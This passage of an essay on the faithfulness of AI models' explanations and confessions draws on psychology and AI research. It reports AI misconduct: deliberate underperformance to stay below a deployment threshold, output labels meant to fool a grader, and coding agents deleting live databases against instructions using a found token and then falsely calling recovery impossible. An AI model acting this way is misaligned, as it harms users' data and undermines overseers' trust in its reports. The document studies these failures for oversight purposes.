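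The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues think detecting an internal change is enough. Singh and colleagues reserve the term for a model that represents its own state as a state, as a program can hold a description of its variables as well as use them. Lindsey lists a similar requirement among his criteria and says he hasn't demonstrated it directly. Researchers also disagree about what models can identify. According to Singh and colleagues, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models notice an anomaly but can't tell which concept caused it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) still described privileged access as debated, and its results did not settle the question for models without special training.

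Whatever the definition, the refund agent's manager needs to know whether her agent can name an ordinary cause of its own decision. Noticing a foreign pattern in its activations is a different skill, and an agent that can do so may still be unable to name such a cause.

### Explanations that help someone else predict

A more practical test is whether an explanation helps an outsider predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a heart patient, an employee or a moral dilemma, and asked for a decision and an explanation. A second model then predicted the first model's decision on a case that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. It made one prediction with the explanation and one without it.

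The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the proportion by which an explanation reduces wrong predictions. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made predictions less accurate. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model had a positive gain, from 11 to 37%. The models tested included some from late 2025, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

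Mayne and colleagues also collected explanations from other models that had made the same decisions. A model's own explanations were more useful than these, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers see this as a sign of privileged access, and it is probably the best such evidence from conditions close to ordinary use. But the advantage could also arise because the other models resemble the original only partly. A model that explains a decision from its general beliefs about heart disease will apply those same beliefs to the next patient, whether or not its explanation drew on the process behind the first decision. Comparing nearly identical models, as Song, Mahowald and Hu did, would be a stricter test.

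About 15% of the smallest model's explanations misled every predictor, as did 6 to 9% of the leading models' explanations. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let it go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The victims' sex had determined its choice, although the principle it gave sounded impartial.

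Most of the failures apparently came from difficulty putting a complicated rule into words, rather than from the hidden bias that example suggests. When models judged who earned more than $50,000 a year, their explanations were misleading more often if the second case differed in education or occupation, but not if it differed in sex, race or age. As in the experiments with homes and films, the test covers only features that the description names, so an explanation could score well and still miss an influence from elsewhere, such as the layout of the prompt.

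### Rewarding a confession

None of these methods would help if a model could identify what it had done wrong but had learned not to report it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train against this. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, the researchers sent another message requesting a confession, a report that listed every instruction the answer should have followed, judged whether it had followed them, and noted any doubts. Another model scored the report only for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the answer. A model that had cheated could therefore keep the reward it had gained by cheating and receive more for admitting it.

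In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after the first sentence, which had 11 words, and kept labeling sentences this way. The labels could fool a grader bad at counting. In its confession, the model said it had not met the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model should usually earn more reward by confessing honestly than by trying to fool the confession's grader. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, so the model does better by using the trick. Once it has, it can easily point to the trick, and the grader can easily check the admission. If a lie would fool the grader half the time, the model does better by confessing as long as the grader accepts true confessions more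 than half the time. OpenAI tested this by using the same weak grader for answers and confessions. During training, the model's answers fooled the grader more often, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually admitted nearly all the failures.

Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unreported must be higher. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed 22% of its misbehaviour.

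OpenAI found that most of these misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. More training of this kind is unlikely to remove them, because the grader rewards the model for a well-supported account of what it believes it did, and can do so without information about what really happened. This can make a model's reports match its beliefs, but it doesn't make those beliefs accurate. If the refund agent has misread the return date, it will honestly report that it followed the rule.

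A model may also confess to an act without giving its reason. In one test, the prompt said that developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%, and some models deliberately gave wrong answers to stay below the limit. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training, but when Barak and colleagues read them, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

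The model could have been withholding the reason or unable to report it. Either way, the two parts of such a confession need different evidence, because the transcript contains the wrong answers but not the motive. On tests that asked whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning trace. On the confession form, the model reports whether it complied with its instructions. As Barak and colleagues point out, a model may honestly answer the questions people ask and say nothing about those they didn't think of.

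They also note that a confessing model has access to the activations from its original answer, which an outside monitor lacks. They haven't yet tested whether this helps. One test would be to ask a model for confessions about its own transcripts and another model's, then compare their accuracy. For now, if the refund agent confessed that it had paid a refund outside the return window, the manager wouldn't have to search the log for the mistake, but she would still have to find out why the agent made it.

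### Questions that people and models can answer

The wording of a question affects how strong the answer is as evidence. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways of finding out whether somebody used a certain subgoal to solve a puzzle. If the experimenter names the subgoal and the person says yes, the answer is weak evidence, because the person can agree without remembering the subgoal. Asking whether the person used any subgoals, and which, is better. The best evidence comes from someone who mentions the subgoal without prompting, since they could hardly do so without remembering it.

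Pressing people for an answer can make their reports less accurate. In one experiment, a boy learned to tell from patterns whether he was about to win on a wheel of fortune, but said he didn't know how the winning patterns differed from the others. When the experimenters insisted, he gave a wrong description. Questions about one occasion are also more likely to get accurate answers than general ones such as "How do you usually do this?", which invite people to theorize. Researchers studying vertigo in combat pilots asked each pilot to recall a particular flight and say what he had seen, heard or felt.

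People report their reasons most accurately when they paid attention to the cause at the time, as they did with the table of homes, and when they are asked soon afterwards. A clear preference probably helps too, since *People confabulate with high confidence* links confident confabulation to decisions based on weak internal variables.

Models' reports have been most accurate about a few factors named in the prompt, and practice in reporting has improved them considerably. They have been least useful when a decision was influenced by something it wasn't supposed to depend on.

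The refund agent is therefore more likely to be right about the photograph of the damaged parcel, which the shop's rules tell it to consider, than about the note of praise, which no rule mentions. If the manager suspects the note, she could first ask the agent what it took into account for this order, and tell it that "I can't tell" is an acceptable answer. She shouldn't begin by asking whether the note played a part, because the agent could easily say yes even if it didn't. If the agent brings up the note unprompted, that would be a good reason to delete the note and run the case again.

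## Explaining a failure after its outcome is known

When the manager asks about the refund, the agent learns two things it didn't know when it paid: the refund was a mistake, and she is unhappy about it. Most people in the experiments described so far learned neither. Nobody told the shoppers that they had chosen bad stockings or blamed the students for naming Tide. Psychologists have found, in separate studies, that knowing the result and being accused each change what people say about a decision.

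### Knowing how it ended

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of how likely it was. Participants read a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated how likely each of four endings had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Fischhoff told four other groups how the war had ended, but he gave each a different ending, so most of them heard something false.

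People who had read only the passage put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57%. False endings also raised estimates. People who believed the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that at 38%, compared with 21% for those who had heard no ending. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew an ending to answer as if they did not, but they still gave it a higher probability than people who had never heard it. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known.

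Fischhoff also asked participants how relevant each fact in the passage was, and their answers depended on the ending they had heard. This matters for explanations of failure because anyone explaining a failure has to pick a few relevant facts from many. The refund agent had read the customer's complaint, the order, the rules and its own notes. Once the manager calls the refund a mistake, the customer's distress looks like something that misled the agent, though it could have served as a good reason for the refund if she had praised it.

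A language model can make this error without a human memory, because the manager's message is part of its context. Telling the model to ignore the result might not help much, since the result would still be in the context. This is a prediction, and Fischhoff's experiments are not evidence for it.

Knowing the result also affects how people judge the quality of a decision. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five studies of this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Participants rated the decision as better when they read that the operation had succeeded than when they read that the man had died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.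 Participants who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count in such judgments. In 2023, Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first study with 692 people and found a larger effect.

The manager can make this mistake too. Suppose that 95 of every 100 customers who describe a crushed parcel are telling the truth, and that the shop has decided to pay such claims without asking for a photograph. The agent then pays a false claim. If the manager asks what went wrong, the right answer may be that nothing did, and that the shop should expect to lose some money this way. If the agent names a fault anyway, the manager could tighten a rule that was working.

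### Signing for a crash

A person accused of something they never did may also accept blame for it. Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel tested this in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996) with 75 students who thought they were in a study of reaction times. A second student, secretly working with the experimenters, read out letters for the participant to type. The experimenter warned participants not to touch the Alt key, because that would crash the program and lose the data. After a minute the computer stopped, and the experimenter, apparently upset, accused the participant of hitting the key. None had hit it, and at first they denied it.

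Kassin and Kiechel varied the typing speed (43 or 67 letters a minute) and whether the second student claimed to have seen the participant hit the key or said that she had seen nothing. The experimenter then wrote out a confession and asked the participant to sign it. Afterwards, in the waiting room, another accomplice asked what had happened, and the researchers noted whether the participant admitted fault without hedging. Finally, the experimenter asked the participant to reconstruct how and when they had hit the key.

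| Typing speed and witness | Signed | Told a stranger they had done it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no witness | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast, no witness | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow, witness | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast, witness | 100% | 65% | 35% |
| All participants | 69% | 28% | 9% |

The three columns measure different things. Some people may have signed to end an awkward scene, since the only threatened penalty was a phone call from the professor in charge. Telling a stranger is better evidence of belief. That belief wasn't wholly unreasonable, because somebody typing fast can't rule out brushing a key beside the space bar, and a witness's claim is evidence. The invented details are harder to excuse, because a participant who explained that they had hit the key with the side of a hand after a particular letter could have said that they didn't remember. Only seven people invented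 details, six of them in the group that typed fast and faced a witness, so the experiment shows that this can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

The agents in the incidents below did delete the data, so their admissions were true. The experiment is relevant to the details given after an admission. Once people accept that they did something, asking them how they did it prompts them to supply details that fit the accusation.

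People more often err the other way. Amy Mezulis and colleagues pooled 266 studies in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (2004) and found that people tend to credit themselves for good results and blame circumstances for bad ones. The average difference was 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

### Excuses or apologies

These findings lead to two rival predictions for agents. If agents explain failures as most people do, they will make excuses. The refund agent would point to an ambiguous rule or a slow database, play down the loss, and perhaps leave out the step it skipped. If agents behave more like the students who signed, they will accept the blame and admit to whatever fault the accuser seems to expect. The refund agent would apologize for rushing and might exaggerate the damage.

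A model asked to explain a known failure might make excuses or apologize. Its training data contains many examples of both. Training that rewards finished work could lead it to gloss over problems, and training on human ratings could lead it to sound contrite. Most of the models in Wu's experiment gave up a choice as soon as the user expressed an opinion, which suggests that an apology is more likely when the user is angry.

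Researchers could use finished sessions to separate the effect of learning the outcome from the effect of being accused. They would copy a session in which the agent paid a doubtful refund and add one of three endings to each copy: the customer had lied, the customer had told the truth, or no news. Half of the copies would continue with a neutral question about the refund and half with an accusation. The agent's conduct is the same in every copy, so if it calls itself hasty only when told that the customer lied, that news produced the diagnosis. Other copies could accuse the agent of a refund that another program had made. An agent that excuses itself would correctly deny making the refund, while one that accepts blame too readily would explain why it paid.

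Public incidents can't show whether agents more often confess or blame something else, partly because an agent that confessed would attract more attention than one that blamed the cloud provider. But they do let us compare each of an agent's statements with the evidence.

### Replit and the rollback

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran commands that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. When asked about it, the agent admitted it had acted without permission and said it had "panicked".

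Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had also told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried a rollback anyway and it worked.

The agent truthfully admitted that it had deleted the data, which Lemkin could see for himself, but its statement about the rollback was false, and he could test that only by trying the rollback. This was the agent's most serious mistake in explaining itself, since a user who believed it might have given up on data that he could still recover. The statement made the damage seem worse than it was, so it fits better with an agent writing the story of a catastrophe, in which the data is usually gone for good, than with one making an excuse. The agent may also not have known what Replit's rollback covered and been guessing about the product it ran on, which Lemkin couldn't tell from its tone.

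"Panicked" is a different sort of claim, because no log could confirm it and nobody has shown that the model was in any state the word would describe. It is what a remorseful employee might say, but it is not much use as a diagnosis because it doesn't identify what in the session led the agent to run a destructive command after being told to stop. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with changes to the product, including separating development databases from live ones, which would protect the data whatever the agent's reasons.

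### PocketOS and the deleted volume

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent, when asked to explain itself, produced "a written confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway published the command, which deleted a storage volume. The agent had authorised it with an access token it found on the user's machine.

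*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes part of the agent's confession. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had decided on its own to do so to fix a mismatch in login credentials. It called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible" and said it should have asked first or found a safer solution.

Crane could check much of this. His messages would show whether anyone had requested a deletion, and the command matches what the agent admitted doing. He could also compare the list of broken rules with the actual rules, which he said were in the project's configuration, according to Futurism. If those rules were in the agent's context, it could have listed the ones it broke without any insight into its decision to delete, and another model with the same files could have written the same list.

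The agent was wrong to call the deletion "irreversible", since Railway's engineers recovered the data, but its mistake was more reasonable than Replit's. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway as saying that until that week, a deletion through its programming interface took effect at once "with no way to undo it", whereas its dashboard allowed 48 hours. Crane also believed the data was lost, and told customers' stories of missing reservations. Mallett reports that the agent had ignored a safeguard against "destructive" or "irreversible" actions, and both adjectives appear in its confession. The agent may have been repeating the terms of the rule it broke rather than reporting on the state of the backups.

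The Tom's Guide article *"I guessed instead of verifying"* takes its title from the agent's explanation of why it deleted a volume. A log would show whether the agent looked up the volume's contents before deleting it. Whether it guessed is harder to check, because the same step would be missing if the agent had no view on the contents or if it held a firm but false belief about them, perhaps because of something misleading in the session. A rule requiring verification would help in the first case but might fail in the second, because an agent that feels sure may not see anything to verify.

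The remedy is also open to question. Asking Crane first would almost certainly have prevented the deletion, but the project already had such a rule and the agent had broken it. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. Until then, one call with one token could delete the database and its backups together, a cause that a confession of personal fault tends to leave out. Crane gave this more weight than the agent's conduct. Mallett quotes him as saying that the story wasn't about "one bad agent or one bad API" but about an industry building such connections faster than it could make them safe.

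### The professor's "carelessness"

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message in which Claude said it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023 and had not yet restored them, according to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), a Chinese report on the screenshot he posted. Claude asked whether he could recover the files through Dropbox or wanted it to try. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), a Saudi report, adds that Claude had found one wrong page reference, between pages 484 and 485, and hadn't made the corrections he wanted.

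This is a good incident report. Claude volunteered it before Baude knew that anything was wrong, named the missing files, stated what it had left undone, and suggested a remedy that worked. Baude could check each statement. Claude probably meant that the files were "not yet restored", since it would hardly have suggested Dropbox if it had meant that they could not be. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) translates the message into Polish as saying that the files could not be restored, which would repeat the Replit agent's error.

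The best-known line comes from a reply quoted in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." The first sentence suggests that Baude had already complained. If so, the agent first listed facts, then added a character flaw to its explanation once Baude was angry. We have only one conversation and don't know exactly what Baude wrote, so this only illustrates the second prediction.

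"Carelessness" also explains very little. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that nobody has disclosed which model Baude used or how it reached his files. The cause could have been a misread instruction, a fault in the tool that handles files, or permissions that were too broad. "Carelessness" loosely describes the first and could mislead him about the other two. To find the cause, he would need the command that deleted the files and the text in the agent's context when it issued that command.

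### Naming the command

Claude gave a more useful answer in an earlier case. In December 2025, after Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac, Claude read the log and picked out the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that `rm -rf` deletes everything listed after it without asking, and that the last item, `~/`, stands for the user's entire home directory. Anyone who knows the shell can confirm that this command would destroy the files.

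In that answer, Claude referred to "the Claude Code instance" as if it were someone else, and it was working from a log the user had provided. It therefore did well as an outside reader. It went beyond the log only when it said that the instance had included the home directory "accidentally". The command can't show whether the model slipped or had a mistaken reason for including `~/`.

The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* gives the agent's explanation as "Sorry, typo", but also reports that the agent had mistaken the home directory for a temporary backup. A typo is a slip in writing a command that one understands correctly. Mistaking one directory for another is a false belief, and an agent with that belief would delete the wrong files even if it typed the command correctly. Rereading the command might catch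 a typo, but catching the false belief requires checking what is in the directory. The models in Cetoli's substitution experiment also blamed small, innocent slips when they had to explain a word they hadn't chosen.

Sometimes the cause lies outside the agent. Cross describes a developer who told Claude Code in September 2026 to change only a test copy of his files. It reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the originals in 103 seconds. The reported cause was a Windows directory junction, a folder that points to another folder, which made the originals appear to be inside the copy. Nobody has independently confirmed the account. If it is right, the agent may have tried to follow the instruction but been mistaken about where the copy ended, so an apology for ignoring the instruction could misstate what went wrong.

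### Told only that it had failed

In all these incidents, somebody knew what had gone wrong and said so. Agents often get less information. A harness may report only that an attempt failed, then prompt the agent to work out why before it tries again. For example, in Reflexion, a method that Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong in each failed attempt, and the harness adds it to the context for the next one. The agent then acts on its own explanation, so a wrong one can affect the next attempt as well as mislead a reader.

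Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined logs of Reflexion runs on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as cooling a mug and putting it in a coffee machine. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already several years old. It had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 tasks, and in 50 of them it failed at least once and wrote a reflection. The researchers measured how often it repeated itself:

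repetition rate = (later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections after the first)

Two reflections counted as near copies if a text-matching program scored them at least 85% similar. The researchers called a task frozen if its rate of near copies was 0.5 or more, and 16 of the 50 tasks were. They searched the 121 reflections from the frozen tasks for the object each task involved, and none named the right one. In the task with the mug and the coffee machine, all 14 reflections discussed a tomato and a microwave, although the game had restated the real task at the start of every attempt.

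Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation. The agent had the correct task in its context but apparently relied on its earlier account, much as Henry built on his false statement about how long he had been married. To test whether the reflections did harm, the researchers ran the 16 tasks again and erased the agent's memory before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts now took one each. The agent still did not complete the other 14 within ten attempts, and the researchers conclude that it lacked the ability to do them.

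They also tried to improve the reflections. In one version, the agent had to quote the failed step before giving a cause and a new plan. In another, a simple program searched the log for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and actions that the agent kept repeating. It added those failures to the prompt so the agent didn't have to find them. The table compares the results on the 16 frozen tasks. All runs except the original ones were limited to ten attempts.

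| Model and method | Reflections naming the object | Average repetition rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original reflections | 0 of 121 | 0.64 | Reports conflict |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no memory | None written | None | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, quoting the failed step | Not reported | Not reported | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, failures taken from the log | 134 of 156 (86%) | 0.10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary reflections | 142 of 142 | 0.53 | 2 |

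In the extra task that the log-based method solved, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It had kept following a search route for a different room. Once the agent saw in the prompt which action had produced no response, it looked for another lamp and finished the task.

GPT-4o-mini, the newer model, named the right object every time but solved no more tasks than GPT-3.5 Turbo did without any memory. It also kept repeating itself, and in one task it copied its numbered plans into the game as if they were commands. Dixit and colleagues counted a reflection as false if it left out the object, but they acknowledge that a reflection can name the object and still be wrong about why the attempt failed.

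A more serious doubt is that the paper's results for the original runs seem to conflict. It reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo solved none of the 16 frozen tasks within ten attempts, but it also lists how many trials each task took to solve, and 12 of the 16 counts are below ten. The 16 counts add up to 121, the same as the number of reflections, which would happen if the agent wrote a reflection after every failure until it succeeded. If so, the agent usually finished tasks while writing about the wrong object, and its memory helped it more often than it hurt.

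That would be strange. Another possible explanation is that the old logs number the tasks differently from the list the researchers used to look up the objects. The agent could then have been describing its real task correctly while the researchers compared its words with a different one. The paper describes no check for this. But the reflections for at least three tasks got the destination right and only the object wrong, which mismatched numbering would produce only by coincidence. Until someone checks the numbering, the figure of 0 in 121 is weaker evidence than it looks.

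The improvement to 86% also has more than one possible cause. The new prompt restated the task, told the agent not to invent its own interpretation, and asked it to name the exact objects. Any of these could have raised the count even without the extracted failures. The lower repetition rate and the task with the lamp are better evidence for the method, though one additional task out of 16 is a small gain.

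Results from other kinds of tasks give the researchers' explanation some support. They argue that an agent told only that it "failed" has to guess at the cause, so it should do better with more specific feedback. In programming problems, where the tests report which check failed, 4 of 23 cases were frozen (17%), compared with 32% in the household game and 82% in a simulated online shop. But these settings differ in many ways besides their feedback. Adding the failed check to the prompt for four frozen programming problems made every new reflection mention the type of error. The agent solved two of the four both before and after the change, but after it failed one that it had previously solved.

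The agent in the online shop also gave a milder kind of bad explanation. In 121 of 218 frozen reflections, it described its mistake, such as clicking the wrong item, without working out whether the size, colour or price had been wrong. These explanations are true but only restate the failure. "Carelessness" is much the same kind of explanation for Baude's files, and a manager would learn nothing new from either.

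### Problems that agents leave out

An agent can also affect what people believe about a task by leaving out that something went wrong. Suppose the refund agent tried to open the customer's photograph of the parcel, received an error, paid anyway, and then reported "refund issued after review".

The omission resembles the self-serving pattern in people because it makes the work look more complete, but it may have a different cause. Training that rewards short, tidy reports could produce the same sentence that an attempt to look good would. The manager could copy the session and add an instruction to list any obstacles, which would at least test whether the agent was able to report the error. The instruction wouldn't say what the obstacle was, so an agent that then mentioned the photograph must have found the error in its context.

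The same agent could therefore fit both predictions if it accepts every accusation but fails to report problems that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's confession training addresses part of this by requiring a report whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

If the harness later keeps the line "refund issued after review" but drops the error message, the agent will have nothing to remind it of the photograph when the manager complains, and it will probably say that the customer's distress swayed it. The manager would do better to ask the agent to list obstacles in every report, including reports on refunds that seem to have gone well, before either of them knows how the case will end.

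## What a record made beforehand does for people

Besides a list of obstacles, the refund agent's manager could ask it to write a note before each payment, giving the result it expects, the steps it will take and its reason for paying. The note might preserve what the agent thought at the time, so that a later complaint can't change the record. It might also make the agent more likely to take the steps it listed, and it might reveal why the agent paid.

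A record can do one of these things and fail at the others. Suppose a man writes on Monday that he will go running on Friday because it clears his head. On Saturday the note still shows what he planned, even if he stayed in bed. If he did go, the note doesn't prove that he ran to clear his head, since he may have hoped to meet a neighbour who runs on Fridays. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied all three functions in people and found that written records preserve thoughts much better than they reveal causes.

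### Remembering a prediction

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) studied predictions about President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, students at two Israeli universities wrote down the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. The researchers collected the sheets without saying they would ask about them again. They later asked the students to write down the same numbers, some groups after two weeks and others after three to six months. They told students who had forgotten a number to give the one they would have given before the trip. Finally, the students marked which outcomes they thought had occurred.

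For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after the longer gap. However, the groups also differed in other ways, and chance could just about explain the difference. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered lower probabilities than they had given, which is close to an even split.

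Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers about events that students believed had happened:

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

On this line, an event that students had first rated at 20% got about 61% the second time. For events they believed hadn't happened, the line was 7 + 0.63 × the original, so 20% stayed at about 20%. The jump to 61% probably exaggerates the effect of the news, because some students must have rated a likely event at 20% in haste and would have given a higher number the second time whatever they had heard.

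This kind of error makes it harder to learn from a surprise. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine someone who gave an event a 30% chance, was unprepared when it happened, and remembers having said 50%. He decides to prepare for anything he gives a 50% chance, so he will be unprepared again when an event he rates at 30% happens.

Making a prediction didn't seem to protect the students' memory. The researchers asked other students, who had made no predictions, what they would have predicted before the trips. For most of the events they believed had happened, about two-thirds of these students gave a higher probability than the typical student had given beforehand. This comparison is rougher, because nobody knows what these students would have written before the trips. Blank and colleagues describe a later study in which Fischhoff found similar distortions in people's memory of how sure they had been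 about facts, such as whether the story of Aladdin came from Persia or China.

The sheets had not changed, and nobody could have measured the error without them. A written prediction therefore protects only someone who goes back and reads it. The manager would need to keep the agent's note where the agent can't rewrite it, and show it to the agent before asking for an explanation. If the harness drops the note from a long session, the agent will have to reconstruct its expectation after seeing the complaint, as the students reconstructed theirs after hearing the news.

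### Heart trials before and after registration

A plan can also restrict what people do later if others can compare it with the result. Researchers testing a drug may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and many other outcomes. Suppose the drug does nothing and they test 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they pick their primary outcome after seeing the data, they can present a chance finding as the result they were looking for. Trial registration requires them to name the primary outcome publicly in advance.

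Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, two (8%) did. Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

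In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers reported a significant benefit on another cardiovascular measure. If they had been free to present that as the main result, 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56%) could have passed as successes, nearly the old rate.

Registration began for all the trials at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some of these other explanations. Researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later treatments were not tested against stronger alternatives. Companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which Kaplan and Irvin would expect to produce more positive results. But better routine care may have left less for new treatments to improve, and the institute's closer involvement in running the later trials may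 also have affected the results.

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000, according to Vaccaro (2026) in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Kaplan and Irvin list start dates before 2000 for 18 of the 25 later trials, so many of the trials had probably begun before anyone could register them there. Their researchers could still have named a primary outcome before seeing the results, but they were not committing themselves before the work began.

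Total deaths are a partial check, because researchers have little freedom in how they count them. If the older treatments had been better, they should also have saved more lives. When Kaplan and Irvin pooled the trials, they found no significant effect on total deaths in either period. Many of the early trials were too small to detect such an effect, so this result is only weak evidence for registration as the explanation.

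### Papers accepted before the results

Psychologists can commit themselves more firmly by submitting a study as a Registered Report. Reviewers assess the proposal and the journal accepts it before anyone does the research (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021). *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

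The researchers' commitment may not explain all of that gap. Journals had agreed to publish the Registered Reports whatever the results, whereas ordinary studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. Researchers also chose whether to use the format, and many used it to retest earlier findings, sometimes because they doubted them.

Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers file a plan without any commitment from a journal, better shows the effect of the plan alone. In 193 psychology studies with an ordinary preregistration, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies without one. The counting rules differed somewhat between the two groups, which could hide a real difference, but a large one seems unlikely. Vaccaro counts the smaller effects and more frequent null results of preregistered studies as early evidence that the reform works, but that pattern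 fits Registered Reports better than ordinary preregistration.

One reason may be that a plan constrains people only if somebody checks whether they followed it. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues checked medical trials in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009). Of 147 adequately registered trials, 46 (31%) showed some discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes. The researchers could judge the effect of the change in 23 of these, and in 19 of the 23 it favoured a statistically significant result. For the COMPare project, reported in 2019, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to call for a letter of correction. The journals published 23 of the letters.

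These researchers departed from their plans even though any reader could look up the plans in the registry and detect the changes. Likewise, the manager would get little from her agent's notes unless she or a program compared them with the log.

The manager also needs a record of her own plans. Vaccaro points out that experiments on AI agents cost so little that a researcher can try many prompts and models and report whichever combination worked. Vaccaro demonstrated the problem using anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate toward it. Across 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment on language models, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse. If the manager reruns the refund case with a dozen irrelevant changes to the prompt, testing each at the 5% level, there is a 46% chance that at least one will appear to matter. She should write down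 beforehand which change she is testing and how large a difference would convince her that it matters.

### Intentions and if-then plans

Registries put pressure on researchers from outside, but people also make plans to bind themselves. Psychologists can test the effect of these plans by strengthening the intentions of a randomly chosen group, for example to exercise more, and then seeing what the group does. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 such experiments in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006). On average, the experimenters raised people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed their behaviour by only 0.36. So intentions do influence action, but a sincere statement of intent is a modest guide to what someone will do.

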